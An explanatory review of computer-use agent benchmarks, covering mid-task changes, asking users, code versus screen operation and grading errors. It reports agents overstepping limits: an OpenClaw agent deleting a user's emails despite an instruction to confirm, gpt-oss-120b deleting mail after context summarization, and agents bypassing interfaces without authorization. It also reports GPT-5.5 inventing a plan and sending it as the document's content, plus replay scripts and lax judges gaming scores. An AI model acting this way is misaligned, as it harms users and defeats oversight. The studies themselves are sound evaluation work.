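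Suppose the requests include a $1,500 laptop from CenTech and a $900 monitor from the previous supplier. The agent should reject the laptop and approve the monitor under the old rules, but do the opposite under the new ones. It therefore has to reconsider requests it has already dealt with, including those it rejected, which it can't do from a list of approved purchases alone.

The notification shows only the first words of the message, so the agent has to notice it and open the channel to learn what changed. An agent working in the terminal or carrying out a batch of actions may not see the notification.

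The models failed this task in different ways. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. This spreadsheet error could have happened without any new messages. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed Emily's Salesforce approval, which arrived late. MiniMax M3 changed the protected row and also missed the approval, although it picked up some of the other corrections.

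XLANG Lab counts ten tasks as changing while the agent works. The table compares results on these with results on all 108.

| Model | Completed, ten changing tasks | Completed, all tasks | Partial score, ten changing tasks | Partial score, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.0% | 13.9% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 13.0% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 8.3% | 22.0% | 41.5% |
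| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 0% | 2.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 0% | 4.6% | 17.9% | 22.3% |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each completed three of the ten tasks, more than twice their usual rate. That could easily be luck, since a model that completes 13.9% of tasks on average would complete three or more out of ten about 15% of the time. The ten tasks also appear to include the dinosaur game that GPT-5.5 passed with a script, which has nothing to do with messages. Sonnet 4.6 earned only about half its usual partial score, so new information may hurt some models badly, but ten tasks are too few to tell.

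Gaia2 has many more tasks of this kind. In one, the user is meeting a friend to view a property, and the agent has to update the calendar if the friend replies with another time or place. The simulated clock keeps running while the model thinks. The best model Froger and colleagues tested, GPT-5 set to reason at length, completed 42% of all scenarios but failed on the time-sensitive ones. These agents also had an advantage over one that works from screenshots and has to spot a small pop-up in the corner, because the harness put notifications of important events directly into the model's context.

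### When an agent should stop and ask

Sometimes the needed fact isn't in any message and only the user can supply it. In the visa task mentioned earlier, a student asks the agent to help with an application for a DS-2019, a document that exchange visitors need for a US J-1 visa, and to make sure there are no problems before submitting. The student's bank certificate shows $12,000 instead of the required $18,000, and according to a warning on the website, applications without proof of sufficient funds will be rejected.

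Opus 4.7 filled in all nine questionnaires and stopped before the final signature. At step 283 it told the user what it had finished, explained the shortfall and asked for an updated certificate. The new file arrived in a hidden folder under a random name, with the same account number, period and deposit date as the old one. The agent noticed this and asked the user about it. The odd location may just be how the test delivers files, but an agent cannot know that. Weaker agents submitted incomplete applications without asking anything.

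In most such cases, the agent should ask when p × L is greater than c, where p is the probability that its best guess is wrong, L is the time lost to a wrong guess, and c is the time a question takes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that 4,310 is the wrong total for Dana's invoice, and that correcting the budget later would take an hour. Guessing would lose three minutes on average, so a question that takes the user one minute is worthwhile, though it wouldn't be at a 1% chance. Guessing makes no sense for the visa, since the agent can't produce proof of money it has never seen.

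Before asking the user a question, the agent should search the mailbox for the answer. Otherwise it will interrupt the user with questions it could have answered itself, and the user may as well do the task alone.

Agents seem to ask too few questions. In her talk on *OSWorld 2.0*, Mengqi Yuan said that agents facing unclear or conflicting information tend to guess or ignore the problem. The original OSWorld didn't test this, because its instructions told agents not to ask questions. OSWorld 2.0 has only six tasks designed to test it. Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each completed one, with partial scores of 52.0%, 51.9% and 43.1%. XLANG Lab takes the gap between Opus and GPT-5.5 as a sign that Opus is better at knowing when to ask, which is possible, but six tasks are weak evidence for it.

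### Invented facts and actions that can't be undone

An agent may invent information instead of looking it up or asking for it. Hu and colleagues describe a run in which a user asked GPT-5.5 to open a document about a team morale project, summarize it, and email the summary to a colleague, Toby, for sign-off. The agent went to the mail program without opening the document. It invented a work plan, a list of collaborators and a deadline of 26 June, and sent them to Toby as if they came from the document.

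The email would have looked normal to Toby. If he signed off, he would be approving a plan the agent had made up, and a correction might reach him only after he had acted on it. To catch the error, the agent or a separate checker would have to trace each name and date back to the document before clicking Send. Checking only that the email is clear and polite would miss it.

Deleting mail can do similar damage. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, although she had told it to confirm before acting. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), she tried repeatedly to stop it remotely and eventually had to intervene in person. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that the same workflow had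 worked on a "toy inbox" for weeks.

A large mailbox can cause this kind of failure by filling the context window. If the harness then summarizes the history, the summary may leave out the user's instruction to wait. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Context Compaction* with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They asked the agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its history was summarized. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorize any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

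The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the instruction in the user's next message reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction therefore accounted for a large share of the deletions, but this agent sometimes ignored the instruction even when it was present.

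Wang and colleagues propose storing such instructions separately and adding them to every summary. In their tests on chats, tool use and research tasks, this preserved over 90% of the instructions. For email, having the harness block every send or delete until the user approves it would be safer still, because the agent couldn't forget or ignore the rule. But the user would have to approve many harmless messages and might stop reading them.

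OpenClaw lets agents use only six shell commands unless someone approves an exception, but such general restrictions don't stop an agent from doing harm through the services it is supposed to use. In one ClawsBench task, an email asks for customer data while a Slack message says that the data is under a legal hold. The agent should refer the request to the data's owner instead of sending anything outside the company. Across the benchmark's safety tasks, the five most successful models on OpenClaw had unsafe action rates of 7% to 23%, and the models that completed more of the ordinary work were not consistently safer.

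## Using code and commands instead of the mouse

Many computer-use agents now have a command line as well as the screen, so they can often change a program's files or data directly instead of clicking through it. Code avoids misclicks and can save hundreds of steps. Many failures have other causes, though. The agents tested on SpreadsheetBench 2 and EmailBench never used a mouse, and the best agent on each benchmark still completed only about a third of the tasks.

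### Filling 400 blank cells

Suppose a sheet lists 500 invoices in rows 2 to 501. Column B should hold the supplier's name, but each name appears only in the first row of that supplier's block, and the other 400 cells are blank. The user wants each blank cell filled with the name above it. Epoch AI describes a similar, smaller task in OSWorld.

An agent that clicks each blank cell and types the name needs about 800 actions. With one action per step, it would use up a 500-step budget after 250 cells. At 28 seconds per step, Claude Opus 4.8's speed in the DevicesWorld tests, the job would take more than six hours. If each click had a 0.5% chance of landing on the wrong row, the agent would have an 87% chance of making at least one such error.

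A skilled person would put a formula in a spare column, fill it down, and paste the results over column B as plain values. An agent can do the same in about ten steps, though it may fill the formula one row short.

With a command line, the agent can use openpyxl, a Python package for editing workbooks. Once it has loaded the sheet, it needs only this loop:

```
for row in range(3, 502):
    if sheet.cell(row, 2).value is None:
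        sheet.cell(row, 2).value = sheet.cell(row - 1, 2).value
```

The loop goes down column B and copies the name from the row above into each blank cell.

| | Clicking each cell | Formula in a spare column | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | about 800 | about 10 | about 4 |
| What the agent must read on screen | 400 cell positions and the name above each gap | one formula and the range to fill | nothing, if it knows where the file is |
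| How it can check the result | scroll through ten screens of names | count the blanks with another formula | count the blanks and compare all other cells with the original file |

The script makes checking easier as well as faster, because the agent can compare thousands of cells exactly instead of reading them from screenshots.

But one wrong assumption in a script affects every row. If some of the blanks are subtotal rows that should stay empty, the script fills those too. If the workbook is also open in Calc, the script changes the file on disk but not the open window, and saving from that window later would overwrite its changes. Openpyxl also drops shapes drawn on the sheet, and it doesn't calculate formulas, so their results are missing until a spreadsheet program recalculates them.

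### The same tasks by code and on the screen

Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal, and that in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts, particularly in spreadsheets. One researcher classified every task and another reviewed a random sample. Epoch AI also saw Claude Sonnet 4 install openpyxl even though its setup gave it no tool for running code.

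A high OSWorld score may therefore partly reflect skill with code. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by running GPT-5.5 on OSWorld twice, once with only commands and code and no view of the screen, and once with only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The same AI judge, which had access to the computer, graded both runs against OSWorld's own requirements.

| Tasks | Passed by code | Passed on screen | Steps by code | Steps on screen |
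|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 91.5% | 89.4% | 9.8 | 30.3 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 73.3% | 78.6% | 19.7 | 27.9 |
| Writer (documents) | 78.3% | 87.0% | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| Several applications | 79.2% | 83.7% | 16.4 | 42.3 |
| All | 79.1% | 77.3% | 14.3 | 29.0 |

Using code halved the number of steps but made little difference to how many tasks the agent completed. It saved the most steps on spreadsheet and multi-application tasks and the fewest on email. Most differences in pass rates are too small to mean much. The Thunderbird percentages are consistent with 11 passes out of 15 and 11 out of 14, so the two agents probably passed the same number of email tasks.

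These results also suggest that the very low office and multi-application scores of 2024 are out of date. When GPT-5.5 works on the screen, it scores above its own average on both spreadsheet and multi-application tasks, so at least for this model, neither is a particular weakness as long as the tasks are short.

Code could help more on longer tasks, because the harness can keep a command's text output much longer than a screenshot. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested phone agents on 45 tasks. Every command-line agent beat every screen agent, with about half as many steps, and no screen agent completed more than 11% of the tasks that involved several apps. The tasks were chosen to suit commands, so the results show how large the advantage can be under favourable conditions, and it may be smaller on typical tasks.

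### Adding a command line on MyPCBench

An agent usually has both the screen and a command line. Jang and colleagues ran four models on all 184 MyPCBench tasks, with and without a command line.

| Model | Completed, screen only | Completed, with command line | Partial score, screen only | Partial score, with command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.9% | 29.3% | 50.5% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.5% | 19.0% | 47.5% | 48.8% |
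| Qwen 3.5 35B | 10.3% | 7.6% | 39.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4.3% | 2.7% | 20.2% | 7.0% |

GPT-5.5 completed ten more tasks with the command line than without it, and GPT-5.4 mini completed one more. Jang and colleagues ran each task only once, so they make no strong claim that the command line helped or hurt the three larger models. The command line clearly hurt the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, which kept mixing up the formats for the two tools and producing actions that the harness couldn't carry out.

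The agents with a command line also received a short hint to use it for reading and calculating, and to do the requested work in the visible programs. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether agents perform better when they do the requested work through code.

The hint mattered more than the tool. In a preliminary run with the tool but not the hint, GPT-5.5's partial score was about 24 points lower than with the screen alone. Jang and colleagues explain that an agent without such a hint tends to find an answer through the command line and stop, without doing what the user asked. Some of the loss may also come from grading, because their judge relies heavily on screenshots.

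The study did not test the Claude models without a command line, so the effect of removing it from the strongest model in the study is unknown. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 82 of the 155 tasks in which it used the command line (53%) and 20 of the 29 in which it didn't (69%). This doesn't show that commands caused failures, since Opus used them more on the harder tasks.

Jang and colleagues suggest that an agent should choose its method according to whether the task requires only an answer or a change in an application. If a user asks how much they usually tip, the agent can use commands to read their orders and then report the answer. If the user asks the agent to move a card on a project board, reading the board's data is not enough, because the agent must also move the card.

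### Ready-made commands

An agent doesn't have to write its own code if someone has already provided a suitable command. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets AI applications call such commands, known as tools. Installing an extension in the code editor VS Code takes at least four steps on the screen but only one MCP tool call.

In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) gave agents 158 tools in addition to the mouse and keyboard. They made some of the tools by having OpenAI's o3 write code for OSWorld's tasks and packaging the code that worked. They took others from existing collections, and reviewers removed duplicates and tools that suited only one task. The team counted 250 of 361 tasks (69%) that the tools could make more efficient. None of the tools were for Thunderbird, so the results don't show whether such tools help in email programs.

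With the tools, o3's success rate rose from 8.3% to 20.4% when limited to 15 steps. Claude 4 Sonnet's rose only from 40.1% to 43.3% when limited to 50. Tools may help most when agents can take few steps, although the two results come from different models. Some of the tools came from solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, so the gains could be smaller on other tasks.

Jia and colleagues conclude that agents use the tools too rarely, because even the best models had a "tool invocation rate" of only about 36%. But this rate counts right choices about using tools only in completed tasks, so it can never exceed the success rate. On their leaderboard, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 43.3% of tasks and had a tool invocation rate of 36.6%, so it made the right choice in about 85% of the tasks it completed. The rate doesn't show how often it made the wrong choice in the tasks it failed.

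The range of available commands can be a more serious problem. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 440 desktop tasks to complete either on the screen or through commands from *CLI-Anything* (2026), which wraps ordinary programs in commands for agents. The command-line agents were not allowed to write scripts that edited files directly.

| Model | All tasks, screen | All tasks, commands | Spreadsheets, screen | Spreadsheets, commands |
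|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 61.1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 63.9% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 33.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% | not tested | 47.2% |

Every model tested both ways did far worse with the commands, especially on spreadsheets. This contrasts with GPT-5.5's results on OSWorld, probably because the OSWorld agent could write whatever code it needed, whereas the commands here could meet only 37.6% of the graders' requirements. Zhou and colleagues attributed 93.8% of a sample of 80 GPT-5.5 failures to commands that were missing or didn't work as described.

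Adding the missing commands raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 48.2% to 69.3%. The commands were chosen using the graders' requirements, so 69.3% is an upper limit, not what a user could expect. Even with the added commands, gaps remained on spreadsheet and web tasks.

Commands were still faster. GPT-5.5 took about three minutes per task using commands, while GPT-5.4 took almost eight using the screen. *OpenComputer* (2026) found the same trade-off on 343 tasks. Screen agents passed more often, but a command-line agent finished in about half the time or less. The two results are not independent, because Zhou and colleagues adapted their tasks from OpenComputer.

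### How GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus fail differently

On longer tasks, models differ greatly in how much they rely on code. For *OSWORLD 2.0*, XLANG Lab labelled the main approach in each run:

| Main approach | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, commands or direct changes to files | 71.3% | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% |
| Visible interface | 4.6% | 26.9% | 13.9% | 11.1% |
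| Deliberate mix of both | 20.4% | 47.2% | 62.0% | 33.3% |
| Searching and retrying without a settled approach | 2.8% | 12.0% | 7.4% | 42.6% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 have nearly the same partial score, so neither approach is clearly better overall, but they lead to different errors. GPT-5.5 tends to produce output that looks right but lacks the structure the application needs. In one task, the agent had to watch a tutorial and build an animated slide in WPS Presentation, a program similar to PowerPoint. The slide had to use Morph, an effect that moves objects smoothly between slides. GPT-5.5 identified the effects in the tutorial, but it generated a series of pictures instead of editable objects. It made a similar error when it overwrote the protected row in the purchase-order workbook.

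Opus 4.7 relies more on the program's visible interface and often works for a long time without reaching the required result. On the same slide task, it searched the menus and edited by hand, but it also ended up with pictures that only approximated the effect.

MiniMax M3 often switched between code and clicking without settling on either. It earned no credit on 45% of the tasks, the most of the four models, compared with 19% for GPT-5.5 and about 22% for Sonnet 4.6. For Opus 4.7, XLANG Lab gives 31% in one passage, but a table implies about 17%.

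XLANG Lab suggests that switching between approaches without settling on one can itself cause an agent to fail. That is plausible, but MiniMax M3 is also the weakest of the four models, and an agent may keep switching because nothing it tries works. Combining code and clicking doesn't seem to be the problem, since Sonnet did so in most of its runs and rarely failed to settle on an approach.

### Tasks that need both

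The main part of *WeaveBench* consists of 114 tasks that require both the screen and code, in areas such as document processing, data analysis and web development. In one task, the agent had to put a 100-line text file into a note-taking program, add a tag and tick a checkbox in the formatted note. It copied the file to the clipboard with a command, pasted it into the program, and ticked the box with the mouse.

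Claude Opus 4.7 passed 1.8% of the tasks with the screen alone, 3.5% with commands alone and 35.1% with both. GPT-5.5 passed 0.8%, 2.6% and 33.3%. The scores with a single method are very low mostly because Li and colleagues accepted only tasks that need both. These scores don't show how common such tasks are in offices. On MCPWorld, an earlier benchmark without this requirement, scores were 70.7% with the screen alone, 53.2% with tools alone and 75.1% with both.

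Agents that could use both the screen and commands still failed about two-thirds of the tasks. In the best runs, agents typically switched between the two 16 times, and after each switch they had to keep track of the task's current state. Li and colleagues attribute less than 4% of the failures of three leading models to misreading the screen or misplacing a click, and 18% to stopping too early.

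The harness, the software that provides both methods to the model, also made a large difference. Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of the tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, but only 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.5 passed 35.1% in Codex and 14.9% in Claude Code. An agent with both methods can therefore still do poorly if its model doesn't work well with the harness.

### The dispute over operating the screen

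Some developers regard clicking as a stopgap. *CLI-Anything* argues that clicking makes agents imitate people, and that stable commands, explicit information about a program's state and results that a program can check would serve them better. In this view, the screen remains useful for people and as a fallback for agents. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) describes a way to build such commands from existing software. It includes separate commands for reading a file's current state, and error messages that identify what the agent needs to fix. In a spreadsheet, a command that reads the file's state could list the formulas that the screen hides.

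Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) makes the opposite case, arguing that agents avoid the interface because they are bad at using it, and that their workarounds won't generalize to real software. Some work can only be done on the screen, and figuring out how a website works internally is harder than clicking a button. Steelman Labs wants a separate, fast model to handle the clicking so that the main model can focus on the task. The company is developing such a model, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

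The argument that commands don't cover every task is strong. Zhou and colleagues' agents failed mainly because commands were missing, even though people had prepared commands for every program in the test. An old accounting system may have none at all. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 estimate that 60% to 80% of business workflows are accessible only through graphical interfaces, though the estimate is too old to rely on. According to the same survey, screens also carry useful signals, such as greyed-out buttons and coloured warnings, which a command may not report.

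The claim that clicking would be more efficient has less support. On OSWorld, GPT-5.5 needed half as many steps with code as with clicking, though a much faster clicking model could offset that advantage. Steelman Labs also says that agents bypassed the intended method on most OSWorld 2.0 tasks. XLANG Lab found that in about a third of their runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed an interface in ways users had not authorized.

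The choice between commands and the mouse may matter less as models improve. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) compared using the screen with using text commands in four competitions, with the same model and the same operations available. The scores were within four points, and the screen did better in two of the four. If this holds for office software, the operations available to an agent matter more than whether it performs them by clicking or by typing commands.

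*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that agents use commands when these are precise enough and properly authorized, and use the screen otherwise. For Dana's invoice, the agent could update the budget by script and reply to her through the mail website. The paper also recommends applying the same rules and keeping the same records for both methods, so an instruction to ask before sending would apply whether the agent clicks Send or runs a command.

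## How accurately benchmarks measure these failures

A benchmark can mark a run as failed even when the agent wasn't at fault. The task may have been impossible, the grader may have rejected a correct result, or the grader may not have checked the place where the evidence of success was. Graders also sometimes give credit for work the agent didn't do.

### Good work marked as failed

One OSWorld task involves the computer's battery percentage, but no agent could pass because the system folder that should describe the power supply is empty on the test machine. On WebArena, a benchmark of imitation websites, an agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommend a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the grader failed it.

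A grader can also lack the evidence it needs. For example, if an agent uses a script to enter Dana's total in cell D14, a judge that sees only screenshots may see a terminal window but never the changed cell.

Dong and colleagues' audit of 150 failed runs gives an idea of how common such errors are. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet each examined every run's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed.

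| Benchmark | Runs audited | Agent really failed | Good work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The benchmarks wrongly marked 23 runs (15.3%) as failures. AssistantBench uses the live web, where agents ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs. OSWorld's scripts mostly rejected valid alternative solutions. WorkArena, which checks records in business software, had no detected errors.

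The 15.3% figure is rough. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 10% to 22%, and the reviewers often disagreed. On the 104 runs they all examined, Claude judged that 7.7% of the verdicts were wrong, while one group of human reviewers judged that 20.2% were. Dong and colleagues also spread their sample across applications and agents, so 15.3% isn't the error rate of any one leaderboard.

Faulty checks caused about 14% of the OSWorld failures, which were actually successes. At that rate, an agent that scores 60% should have scored about 66%, and one that scores 90% about 91%. The rate could well be higher for strong agents, because they have fewer genuine failures but are graded by the same faulty checks.

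Dong and colleagues attributed 39.3% of the 122 genuine failures to problems with checking and responding to feedback, 35.2% to planning, and only 13.9% to carrying out actions or finding the right place on the screen. The rest were ambiguous or fitted none of these groups.

### Credit for work not done

Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so their results don't show how often benchmarks pass bad work, though this clearly happens. A grader that checks only the final answers would pass the MBABench workbook that added up the wrong quarters but happened to get the right totals. An AI judge may also accept an agent's report of work the agent never did. Hu and colleagues tried to prevent this in CUA-Recovery by telling their judge to ignore any claim that appears only in the agent's final message.

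An agent can also score well on a fixed test without being able to do similar work elsewhere. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes a one-megabyte script that outperformed leading models on prominent benchmarks by repeating recorded actions without looking at the screen.

Replaying saved runs works because the test computer starts each task in the same state. Suppose someone runs an agent ten times on every task and saves one successful run for each task that has any. If the computer always responds in the same way, a script that replays those runs completes every task the agent completed at least once. The paper proves that in such an environment the script's expected score equals the agent's chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, where k is the number of times the agent ran each task.

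This shows only that a high score on a fixed test can't rule out replay of memorized actions, not that real agents do it. Epoch AI rates OSWorld's contamination risk (the risk that models have already seen its tasks or solutions) as medium. An agent with internet access may also find a benchmark's answers during the run. Changing the file names, layouts and data between runs would defeat a simple replay script.

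### Why an agent that succeeds once can fail the next time

Most benchmark scores come from one run per task, but an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured this on OSWorld in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. Agent S3, using GPT-5, completed about 78% of tasks in at least one of ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten, so its results were inconsistent on about 42% of tasks. The 78% figure is relevant when someone can check ten results and keep the best. An unattended monthly report has to be right every time, so the 36% figure is more relevant there.

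One cause of different results between runs is randomness in the model's choice of words, which can lead to different actions. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness from three smaller models by always taking the most probable next word and preventing other requests on the server from affecting the result. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three models still passed some tasks in one run and failed them in another, possibly because of small differences in timing, such as a window opening slightly later.

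The next table shows their results for stronger models. The first number is the average success rate of a single run, and the second is the share of tasks completed in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 57.6% / 45.4% | 70.2% / 61.2% | 50.8% / 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the computer | 56.1% / 41.6% | 67.5% / 55.7% | 51.6% / 35.5% |
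| Clearer instructions | 68.1% / 57.6% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 55.5% / 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a refined plan | 72.5% / 65.1% | 73.0% / 66.2% | 56.3% / 42.4% |
| Up to five retries without specific feedback | 64.5% / 55.7% | 73.2% / 66.8% | 62.3% / 49.6% |
| Up to five retries with specific feedback | 73.0% / 63.2% | 77.4% / 70.6% | 72.7% / 63.4% |

Cosmetic changes that didn't affect the task made Claude noticeably less reliable. The drop for GPT-5 could be chance, and Kimi hardly changed.

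Vague instructions had a larger effect. If a user asks for "the total" from an invoice, an agent may enter the amount before tax in one run and after tax in the next, while the grader accepts only one of them. Clearer instructions helped all three models, GPT-5 most. But Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used the grading scripts to write those clearer instructions, so some of the apparent unreliability was a mismatch between the original instructions and the grading criteria. An ordinary user has no grading script but could answer a question from the agent, which is closer to the specific feedback in the last row.

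Agents also change their plans between runs. An agent might type a number into Calc in one run and edit the file with a script in the next, and the two methods can fail differently. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to make behaviour more stable by giving each agent a plan and refining it over two rounds. This clearly helped GPT-5. Claude got worse after the first round and ended about where it had started, and Kimi's final gain could be due to chance. A fixed plan therefore doesn't help every agent, perhaps because the agent repeats any mistakes in the plan.

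### GPT-5.5's three scores on MyPCBench

Hu and colleagues argue that judges that rely on screenshots underestimate agents that work in the terminal. As evidence, they report that GPT-5.5's score on MyPCBench rises from 45.1% to 85.0% when the judge also reads terminal output. But the first version of the MyPCBench paper, by Jang and colleagues, gives the model a score of 29.3%. The 45.1% matches a later result in Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official ranking as of July.

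| | First version of the paper | July leaderboard | CUA-Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 29.3% | 45.1% | 85.0% |
| Partial score | 54.1% | 83.6% | 92.2% |
| Attempts per task | one | not given | any of three |
| Limit | 100 turns | 100 steps | 150 steps or one hour |
| Judge | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | not given | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Evidence | actions and screenshots | not given | also terminal and tool output |

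The leaderboard lists no reason for the rise from 29.3% to 45.1%. GPT-5.5's average number of steps changed from 45.8 to 43.5, so the later score probably comes from new runs. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 39.1% to 50.5% while its average stayed at 45.8 steps. The most likely explanation is that someone regraded the same runs, in which case the change in grading alone raised Sonnet's score by about 11 points.

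Several changes contributed to the rise from 45.1% to 85.0% on MyPCBench, and the extra attempts may have contributed the most. If GPT-5.5 had a 45.1% chance on every task, three independent attempts would give it an 83.5% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.549³). Two extra attempts could not achieve more than this, because real tasks differ in difficulty and retries add nothing on tasks that an agent always passes or always fails. On OSWorld, GPT-5's results imply that it completed between 64% and 82% of tasks at least once in three attempts, up from 57.6% in one. Retries could therefore explain much of the rise on MyPCBench, but probably not all of it.

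Hu and colleagues also gave the judge a more lenient rule, telling it to accept any route to the required result, even when a criterion names an application. Under the newer rule, the judge might well pass the Claude run described earlier, in which the agent read the project tracker only through commands. The right verdict depends on whether the user wanted the projects opened or only needed the information in them.

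For a rough comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 68.9% of the tasks in Hu and colleagues' test and 62.0% on the leaderboard, where it had no command line but could take up to 200 steps. GPT-5.5 went from 17 points behind Opus on the leaderboard to 16 points ahead in the newer test. Both models had three attempts in the newer test, so GPT-5.5's much larger gain fits the claim that the original grading undervalued its terminal work. This is weak evidence, though, because the set-ups differed.

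The human check of the new judge doesn't settle the question either. It covered 80 tasks attempted by Qwen3.5-35B and EvoCUA-32B, but no attempts by GPT-5.5. EvoCUA has no command line, and Qwen used one for less than 1% of its actions in Jang and colleagues' runs, so the check provides little evidence of how well the judge grades work done in a terminal. Grading the same GPT-5.5 runs with both judges, with one attempt per task, would show how much the terminal output affects the grades, but Hu and colleagues report no such test.

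### OSWorld 2.0 scores from different sources

Hu and colleagues also cite 44.3% as the best completion rate on OSWorld 2.0, without giving the release or the settings. That figure is the higher of Snorkel AI's two very different results for Claude Opus 5.

A model's score can change between the benchmark's June and August releases even if the model doesn't. It can also change when a tester leaves out the tasks that need internet access. Suppose an agent completes 40 of the 108 tasks, or 37%. If the tester drops 28 online tasks, of which the agent completed five, its score rises to 35 out of 80, or 44%. The score would fall for an agent that did better on the online tasks than on the rest.

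Scores on modified tasks are harder to interpret. A company may repair a faulty task or accidentally make a difficult one easier, and the score alone doesn't show which happened. Anthropic's score for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from modified tasks and grading, so it isn't directly comparable with either score for Opus 5.

Using a different AI judge may change partial scores little but completion rates a lot. The average partial score could change by at most 11.53 points, because the judge's questions carry only that much weight. But if a stricter judge rejected one minor point in each of ten completed tasks, the completion rate of an agent with 40 completions would drop from 37% to 28%, while its partial score would hardly change.

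Even scores on the same release and offline subset may not be comparable. Google, for example, reported the best of three attempts. The safest comparisons are between models that one team ran with the same tasks, grader, step limit and number of attempts. Dong and colleagues recommend giving tasks, test computers and graders a shared version number, which would at least make mismatched scores easier to spot.

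### Letting users choose the tasks and the winner

Agents may also rank differently when people bring their own tasks. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users set up a Windows or Ubuntu desktop and wrote a request, which two anonymous agents attempted on identical computers. The user watched recordings of both attempts, then judged whether each agent had succeeded and which was better. The researchers kept 2,201 of 3,418 votes, covering 12 models. Most of the 1,058 users were paid participants.

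In Elo ratings calculated from the votes, Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 1,167, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 1,140. The 27-point gap means that Claude Sonnet 4 would beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 54% of the time, ignoring ties.

For the five models in Wang and colleagues' comparison chart, the Arena ranking differs only modestly from OSWorld's, although they emphasize how much it differs from those of fixed benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 is first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet last in both rankings. UI-TARS-1.5 is second on OSWorld but third on the Arena leaderboard, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The chart contradicts the leaderboard by placing UI-TARS-1.5 fourth.

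In a more informative comparison, they divided 1,000 user requests into those that resembled OSWorld's tasks and those that didn't, then recalculated the ratings for each group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first in both groups, but UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the OSWorld-like requests. A model's rank on OSWorld therefore depends partly on which tasks OSWorld includes.

User votes also reflect more than whether an agent succeeded. Users judged that UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded 49.9% of the time and OpenAI's Operator 37.4%, yet their ratings were only 28 points apart. Users gave agents credit for correcting mistakes and asking sensible questions, even when the work was incomplete. Someone watching a recording could also easily miss a formula filled one row short. The ranking is a better guide to what users like than to whether a workbook is correct, and it covers only models from 2025 or earlier.

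### What failure labels can show

A figure such as "a third of failures are planning errors" depends on who read the runs and what they counted. The main studies classified failures in different ways.

| Study | Who assigned the labels | What received a label | Several labels allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLANG Lab, OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-5.5, checked by people | each run | yes |
| Jang and colleagues, MyPCBench | not stated | each failed criterion | no |
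| Hu and colleagues, CUA-Recovery | ten graduate students | each failed run | no |
| Dong and colleagues | two AI models and two groups of people | each genuine failure | no |
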